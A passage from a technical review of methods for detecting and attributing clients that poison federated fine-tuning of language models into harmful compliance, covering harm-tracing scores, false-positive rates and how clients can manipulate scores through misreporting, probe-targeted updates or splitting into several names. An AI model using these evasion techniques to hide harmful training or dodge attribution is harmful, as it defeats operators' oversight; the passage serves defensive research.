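The classifier also requires LoRA's A matrices to start from the same random values in its training and in the federated run. The gradient for B depends on A, so the same data produce a different pattern of changes in B when A is different. A server could choose these values, since it sends out the first model, but Tao and colleagues warn that real systems may not guarantee a match. Influence scores avoid these problems because the server recalculates g from the current model in each round.

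There is better evidence on unfamiliar harms from outside federated learning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned models on harmful compliance, on refusals or on ordinary tasks. They averaged the resulting updates into a harmful reference μ_C and a harmless reference μ_N, in which refusals and ordinary tasks count equally. Their method, TRACE, then approximates an unknown update as a mixture:

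Δ ≈ a μ_C + b μ_N

where a and b cannot be negative. The score is a/(a + b). An update with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 therefore scores 0.33.

Bao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures with between 0% and 100% harmful examples. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the TRACE score was at least 0.986 for every model. To check that TRACE was not just responding to harmful topics, they also trained pairs of models on the same requests in the same order. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE told them apart with an AUROC of 0.988, whereas a method that recognised only the topic would have scored about 0.5.

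TRACE also worked on unfamiliar data. Its AUROC was 1.000 when the harmful examples came from a different data set than the examples used to build the references, and 0.9998 on independent data with no prompts in common. PEFTGuard, a supervised classifier of adapter weights, scored 0.33 and 0.35 in the same tests. So harmful compliance seems to leave a pattern that carries over between data sets, but a classifier trained on labelled weights does not necessarily find it. Safe-FedLLM uses a different classifier, which might do better.

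Bao and colleagues examined the complete result of fine-tuning a trusted model for about 100 steps. A federated client may take only ten steps, and it starts from a model that other clients have already changed. A server could train new references from the current model in each round. Four to eight references of each kind gave nearly the full accuracy in Bao and colleagues' tests, but nobody seems to have tried retraining references each round in federated training.

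The TRACE score also doesn't measure how much harm an update did. Doubling the update doubles both a and b, so the score stays the same. The score mainly reflects the harmful share of a client's data, and a server would still need to measure the change in H to know how much damage the client did.

### Screening without labels

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, tried to find malicious clients without labelled examples. Their method, published in August 2026, looks only at the normalisation layers, small parts of a language model that rescale the signals passing between larger layers. The server works as follows:

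1. It records how each client changed the parameters of these layers and keeps the latest record for every client it has seen.
2. It calculates the median and the typical spread of each parameter's change across all the recorded clients.
3. It measures how far each of the round's clients lies from the median.
4. It tests whether these distances fit one group of clients better than two. If two groups fit better, it merges only the updates from the group closer to the median.

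Li and colleagues simulated 200 clients and trained three small models from scratch. When 40% of clients were malicious, FedLNS had lower perplexity than all six older defences in every test. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In the test with the largest gain, perplexity was 1,287 with FedLNS and 1,580 with the best alternative.

This attack was very different from Ye and colleagues', because its malicious clients replaced every word the model was supposed to predict with a random one, so their training conflicted directly with that of honest clients. A client that teaches harmful compliance uses fluent, correct language, so its changes to the normalisation layers may well be close to the median, in which case FedLNS would keep it. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest changes to these layers from their threat model.

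FedLNS has a more basic problem with LoRA, which usually leaves the normalisation layers frozen, so clients send no changes to those layers for the server to compare. Clients would have to train these layers as well, which adds few parameters, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Finding unsafe training examples by their gradients

Researchers have used gradients to find individual examples that make a model less safe in centralised training. A client's update combines the effects of many examples, so this work gives some idea of how well an influence score might perform.

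In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples with little openly harmful content. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe replies, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They tested the models with an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%. The gradients evidently contained information about safety that was not apparent from the text.

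Many of the removed examples were ordinary, such as greetings, simple arithmetic and short programming tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of compliance, but they stress that they have not established this. If they are right, this would support Ye and colleagues' explanation, but it would also mean that honest clients with plain question-and-answer data will have positive harm scores. Reddy and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen by their gradients, raised an attack's success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

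The method also removed about 40% of the examples in two data sets designed to make models safer, including plain refusals of harmful requests. A refusal responds to the same request as a harmful answer, which probably makes their gradients similar. A client that contributes refusals could therefore look harmful unless the server subtracts a suitable control, such as the gradient for refusing the same requests.

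Gradients are less reliable when the harm has little to do with the training data. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of the models' harmful replies on other topics. Scores from this comparison separated insecure from secure examples with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. When they used the models from before fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. A federated server that calculates g early in training might therefore miss clients whose data cause this kind of harm only later.

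The choice of harmful answers also mattered. When Reddy and colleagues used the Qwen model's gradients with harmful replies from the Mistral model, the AUROC was 0.247, so secure code usually scored as more harmful than insecure code. Using Mistral's gradients with Qwen's replies gave an AUROC of 0.832, almost as good as using Mistral's own replies. A server that prepares its harmful answers with a different model from the one being trained could therefore get misleading scores.

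Harmful behaviour is also harder to trace when the model's replies are long. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among more than 40,000 harmless ones. They found that most words in a long harmful reply are harmless and dilute the signal from the few that matter. When they used a small set of human-checked unsafe training examples instead of the model's replies, their method beat the best existing content classifiers by up to 7.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall. A federated server cannot inspect clients' examples, but it could use public examples of harmful training data in the same way.

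Gradient methods often find only some of the harmful examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* compared several methods on 5,000 examples, of which 250 were harmful. With LESS, the best of the older methods, 90% to 98% of the ten highest-ranked examples were harmful, depending on the model, but only 24% to 29% of the top 250 were. With standard influence functions, 10% to 23% of the top 250 were harmful, compared with 5% by chance.

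Identifying a harmful client could be easier than identifying a harmful example because a client's update combines many weak signals. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.604 means that harmful examples score 0.37 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. If errors were independent, a client with 500 harmful examples would have an average score about 8 standard deviations (of such averages) higher than a client with 500 harmless ones. If only 5% of the client's examples were harmful, the gap would shrink to about 0.4. Stable differences between honest clients would make the harmful client harder to identify in both cases.

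### The missing federated test

No published experiment seems to have tested influence scores or Shapley values on clients that teach a language model to comply with harmful requests. In the closest experiment, ProToken, Gill and colleagues traced a planted refusal. They chose a refusal because it could only have come from the clients with the trigger, whereas a normal reply may also draw on what the model learned before federated training. The high detection rates for HGS-Shapley come from classifiers of images and forum posts, so they don't show whether it would detect clients that teach harmful compliance.

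Computing time is not the obstacle, because Ye and colleagues' simulation had only three clients per round. At the speeds assumed earlier, exact Shapley values for all 100 rounds would take a little over two hours to compute, plus the judge's time.

The choice of H would matter a lot. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the final models with and without the attack differed on about 209 of the 520 requests. The malicious clients would have sent about 90 updates over 100 rounds, so each update accounts for only 2.3 answers on average. Log-probabilities would therefore probably work better for H than counts.

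A fair test would also need a wider range of honest clients. In the main experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, the honest clients had general chat logs, which are fairly easy to tell apart from a data set of harmful answers. Including the poison-control centre from the earlier example, or a charity that trains the model to refuse, would show more clearly whether a score measures harm or only closeness to harmful topics.

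## Unstable scores, wrongly accused clients and manipulation

A score can rank clients well on average and still be too unreliable to justify excluding a particular client. Before acting on a score, an operator needs to know how much of it comes from chance, how many flagged clients are likely to be honest, and whether a client could have manipulated the scores.

### How far Shapley scores move

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, tested whether a client's share of the credit depends on how the server merges updates. They trained image classifiers on four data sets with three or five honest clients, and split the data among the clients in three ways, from very unequal to nearly equal amounts. They compared eight aggregation methods, including plain averaging, the trimmed mean and Krum. They repeated each combination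 with 70 random seeds and three lengths of local training, for a total of more than 20,000 training runs. In each run, the server calculated Shapley values every round, summed them with more weight on early rounds, and converted the totals into percentages.

With three clients, the same client's share differed by as much as 50 percentage points between two aggregation methods. The largest gap between plain averaging and another method was 30 points. A follow-up study, *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), found a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across the eight methods in several settings.

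Neither study reports how often the ranking of clients changed, but it probably changed often when clients had similar amounts of data. Geimer and colleagues treated each client's share of the data as its correct score. In the most equal division among three clients, those shares typically differed from one third by about 3 points. The largest error in any client's score averaged 6 to 7 points, even with plain averaging, so giving every client the same score would have been more accurate.

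When the aim is to trace harm, some of this change in scores is not error. Krum had by far the largest errors, up to 51 points on average for the worst-scored client. But a client whose update Krum never chose contributed nothing to the model, however much data the client had. A score describes what an update did under one aggregation method, so an operator who changes the method should not reuse old scores.

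### Where the errors come from

Sampling noise arises when the server estimates Shapley values from random joining orders. It is the easiest error to reduce, because the server can sample more orders or, with ten clients or fewer, measure every coalition.

Training itself is also random. A client that trains twice on the same data, with the examples in a different order, sends two different updates. A score may be exact for each update and still be a poor guide to the client's data. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave five clients increasingly bad labels, from entirely correct for the first client to entirely random for the fifth. They repeated the training ten times with plain averaging and scored the clients with GTG-Shapley:

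| Client | Labels replaced at random | Average share | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.203 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.193 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.197 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.218 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.189 | 0.025 |

The average scores of the best and worst clients differ by 0.014, which is less than the spread in either client's scores, and the highest average belongs to a client with mostly random labels. GTG-Shapley's shortcuts may be partly responsible. A score based on cosine similarity ranked all five clients correctly, with almost no spread. This was an easy case, because the clients' data were otherwise IID and bad labels were the main reason their updates differed.

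*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) derives the expectation and variance of Shapley values when the data are uncertain. A server could use such a variance to give each score a margin of error.

A small probe set adds a third kind of error. Suppose adding one client's update makes the model answer 12 more of 520 harmful requests and refuse 8 that it used to answer. H then rises by 4 answers, or 0.77 percentage points, with a standard error of about √20/520, or 0.86 points. A different set of 520 requests could easily have given the client a negative score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

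Honest clients with unusual data, such as the poison-control centre, may have accurate positive scores, but an operator would be wrong to read those scores as evidence of an attack. A control score like the one in FLForensics can prevent only some of these mistakes.

### When most flagged clients are honest

Suppose a server scores 1,000 clients, of which 10 are harmful. It flags all 10, along with 3% of the 990 honest clients, which is about 30. Even with this low error rate, about three in four of the roughly 40 flagged clients are honest.

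The same detector would look excellent in most of the experiments described so far, in which 20% to 40% of clients were malicious. The table shows how the share of wrong flags depends on the number of harmful clients, if the server always detects them:

| Harmful clients among 1,000 | Wrong flags, if the server flags 3% of honest clients | Wrong flags, if it flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7% | 0.2% |
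| 100 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 75% | 9% |
| 1 | 97% | 50% |

An operator rarely knows which row applies. It is also hard to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 0.1%. If the server flags none of the 80 honest clients in a test, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Jia and colleagues usually simulated about that many honest clients when they tested FLForensics. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest clients with no false flags, and those clients would have to be as varied as the real ones.

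### What repeated rounds cure

More rounds can make the problem worse or better, depending on how the server uses them. If it excludes a client after a single flag, and each honest client has an independent 3% risk of being flagged in every round, 95% of honest clients will have been flagged after 100 rounds. If it instead requires a flag in both of two rounds, the expected number of the 990 honest clients it wrongly excludes falls from 30 with a single round to 0.9.

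That improvement depends on the errors being independent. Suppose 20 of the 30 false flags come from honest clients with unusual data and the other 10 from noise. In the second round, the server flags the same 20 again and almost none of the 10. Of the 30 clients that now have two flags, 20 are honest. Further rounds will not clear them, because their data stays unusual. Averaging scores has the same limit. It reduces the noise but not the effect of unusual data, so the case against these clients looks stronger.

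If the server uses the same probe prompts in every round, an unrepresentative set causes a persistent error. Drawing new prompts each round turns this error into noise that averages out.

*FedRandom* shows the difference between reducing noise and removing a persistent error. In each round, the server merges the clients' updates with a method chosen at random from five, and the clients' scores are averaged over 30 complete training runs. Geimer and colleagues found that this reduced the spread of the scores by at least a factor of four compared with running each of eight methods once. Part of that gain may come from leaving out Krum, which is among the eight methods but not the five.

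The distance from the benchmark, again each client's share of the data, fell much less. Geimer and colleagues report a reduction of more than a third in half of the settings, but their detailed results show a reduction that large in only 3 of 36, with a median of about 11%. Some of the remaining distance may come from the benchmark itself, since the amount of data a client has is only a rough guide to its effect. Another drawback for tracing harm is that the method needs 30 new training runs, none of which produced the harmful model.

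### Clients that misreport their data

The clients discussed so far have not tried to influence their scores, but they have a reason to once a score determines payment or exclusion. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that want a high value because they are paid for it. Each client's data consist of several blocks, such as apartment listings from different regions. To value the blocks, the server has the clients retrain the model on many combinations of them. The server cannot see the data, so a client can train on something other than the blocks it was assigned.

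A client can gain from a good or a bad model, depending on its share of the blocks in the combination. Suppose a client owns 4 of the 12 blocks, or one third. If a combination of six blocks includes only one of the client's, the client is under-represented, and its total Shapley value rises when that model performs badly. If a combination of four includes three of the client's blocks, the client is over-represented, and its value rises when the model performs well. A client that knows this can raise its value by helping some models and damaging others.

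Bayesian incentive compatibility, a term from auction theory, is the property that removes this temptation. Under a valuation with this property, honest reporting gives a client the highest expected value and leaves the others with the lowest expected total value, whatever the client believes they will report. Zheng and colleagues prove which valuations have this property among those that satisfy linearity and efficiency. A client's value must depend only on models trained on clients' complete data sets, and it must never fall when a model that includes the client's data improves.

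The ordinary Shapley value over blocks fails this condition. The proposed alternative, Truth-Shapley, first calculates Shapley values with whole clients as the players, then divides each client's value among its blocks with a second Shapley calculation. The Shapley value is therefore compatible with honest reporting as long as the players are clients rather than blocks of their data.

In the experiments, three clients shared 11 or 12 blocks, and one client, chosen at random in each of 90 runs, tried to inflate its value. The table gives the average increase in the attacker's value for three kinds of federated learning, in which the clients had different samples, different features of the same samples, or both:

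| Valuation | Different samples | Different features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value over blocks | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are huge mainly because the honest values were close to zero. The zeros for Truth-Shapley are less informative than they look, because the simulated attacker misreported only when it could gain by doing so. It never could under Truth-Shapley, so it behaved honestly. The inflated values also led to worse choices of data. When the server kept only the two highest-valued blocks in the first setting, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.5% with the ordinary Shapley value and stayed at 90.6% with Truth-Shapley.

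This attack matters when the server asks clients to train again. It does not affect a server that calculates Shapley values from stored updates, because each client has sent one update and cannot vary it by coalition. The proof also assumes that a client believes its real data produce the best model it can offer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes clients that also want to damage the model.

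A harmful client that wants a low harm score has an incentive to train on clean data when the server repeats the training, and no method of dividing up the harm will make it repeat its harmful behaviour. This also weakens the most thorough removal test, retraining without the suspect. If another client caused the harm but behaves well during retraining, the harm disappears and the suspect looks guilty.

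### Updates designed to change a score

A client can also design its update to change the scores. Pejo and colleagues tested two such attacks with five clients, on census records and photographs of clothing. They let the attacker read the other clients' updates before sending its own, which they describe as a worst case.

In the first attack, the attacking client chose the update that would give it the highest contribution score. This worked only when the attacker had the server's entire test set. With IID census data, the attack roughly doubled the attacker's GTG-Shapley score in the third round and tripled its leave-one-out score. The attack also improved the model, and Pejo and colleagues concede that the attacker deserved its higher score by the agreed measure.

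The equivalent for harm would be an update that lowers H on the server's probe prompts. If the model then refuses those prompts but answers similar ones, the score is correct for the probe set but misleading about the model's wider behaviour. The server therefore has to keep at least some of its prompts secret.

The second attack aimed to reduce another client's contribution score. The attacker needed only 1% to 3% of the test set. With non-IID data, the target's score changed significantly in every test, because a client with distinctive data is easier to single out. With IID census data, most of the changes were not significant. However, the attacker's own score fell by more than the target's, and repeating the attack for several rounds made the shared model visibly worse.

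When scores measure harm, one client can make an honest client look harmful by raising its score. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are vulnerable to this because they depend on how the clients' updates combine. The influence score p_i g · Δ_i avoids the problem, at least within a round, because it uses only the starting model and the client's own update. If a client has a high Shapley value and a low influence score, its apparent harm depends on the curvature of the loss or on other clients' updates, and the operator should find out which before blaming the client.

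### One participant under several names

All of these scores treat each client as a separate participant, but one organisation could enter as several. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), participants A and B create a value of 1 together and nothing alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A enters under two names and all three names are needed to create the value, each name gets 1/3, and A's total rises to 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can give every reported name its exact Shapley value and also prevent participants from gaining by splitting into several names.

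A participant that wants to avoid blame may still benefit from using two names, even though it would not want the higher total. If the server flags every client with a score above 0.4, it flags A in the first case and neither of A's names in the second.

Splitting can also lower the total blame, as an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows when applied to harm. Suppose the model becomes harmful once the updates' combined strength reaches 6, and A and B each contribute 5. Each gets 1/2 of the blame. If B enters as five clients with a strength of 1 each, A's update is the one that makes the model harmful in every joining order except those in which A joins first. A's Shapley value rises to 5/6, and B's five names share the remaining 1/6, or 1/30 each. B's total blame has fallen by two thirds.

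Burnat and Davidson measured the effect on payments with eight simulated data providers. A provider that split its data among three names received 1.60 times its honest Shapley value, and 1.74 times if it also submitted copies of its examples. They then grouped near-identical examples and treated each group as one player:

| Valuation | Split only | Split with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value per name | 1.60 | 1.74 |
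| Similar examples grouped | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Names grouped by known owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Grouping similar examples removed the gain from copying but did not reduce the gain from a plain split, in which no two names share an example. Loosening the definition of similarity raised the gain from a plain split to 1.84, because the method then merged unrelated providers.

A federated server is in a weaker position because it receives only updates and cannot compare examples. Similar updates may come from one owner using two names or from two honest hospitals with similar patients. To link names reliably, the server needs evidence from outside the training data, such as verified accounts or licence records. A consortium can check who its members are before they sign a contract, which is not possible in a system of anonymous phones. The scores that clients calculate under secure aggregation do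 not solve this problem either, because the threat model used by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues excludes split identities and collusion. If the server can link several names to one owner, it should score them as a single client.

### Evidence to require before excluding a client

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) says that a wrongly accused client may lose its reputation, its payments and its place in future projects. It advises developers to ask whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an attacker. If one flag in four is correct, as in the base-rate example, excluding every flagged client makes sense only if missing a harmful client does more than three times as much harm as excluding an honest one.

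For most operators, a flag should therefore start an investigation. Before excluding a client, a server should do the following:

1. Measure H again on held-out prompts that it has not used for scoring and has not shown to any client. A client with the highest of 1,000 scores probably owes part of that score to luck, and new prompts remove the luck that came from the old ones. They also expose an update that was tuned to the old probes.
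2. Rebuild the round's model from the stored updates without the suspect, and measure H on the held-out prompts. This avoids relying on clients to train again.
3. Repeat the removal for several unflagged clients with similar weights. Removing almost any update changes H a little, so the suspect's removal should lower it by clearly more than theirs.
4. Remove suspects together as well as separately, in case each update is enough to cause the harm on its own.
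5. Run the same tests with control prompts, such as harmless questions on the suspect's subject.

The third step gives weak evidence from a single small round. One of ten clients always has the largest effect, so each has a 1 in 10 chance of coming out worst even if all ten are alike. If the operator names a suspect first, the chance that it then comes out worst in three further rounds by luck is 1 in 1,000. Such a result makes noise an unlikely explanation, but the client could still be honest and have unusual data.

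While the tests run, the server can reduce the suspect's weight, which is easy to reverse. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a defence that temporarily limits the influence of flagged clients and lets them regain trust if they behave steadily. The operator can also ask the client to check its records.

The removal test should also measure what the model loses. Leaving out a poison-control centre might lower H but also remove most of what the model has learned about treating poisoning. The operator might then prefer to keep the centre and train the merged model to refuse dangerous requests, as Ye and colleagues did.
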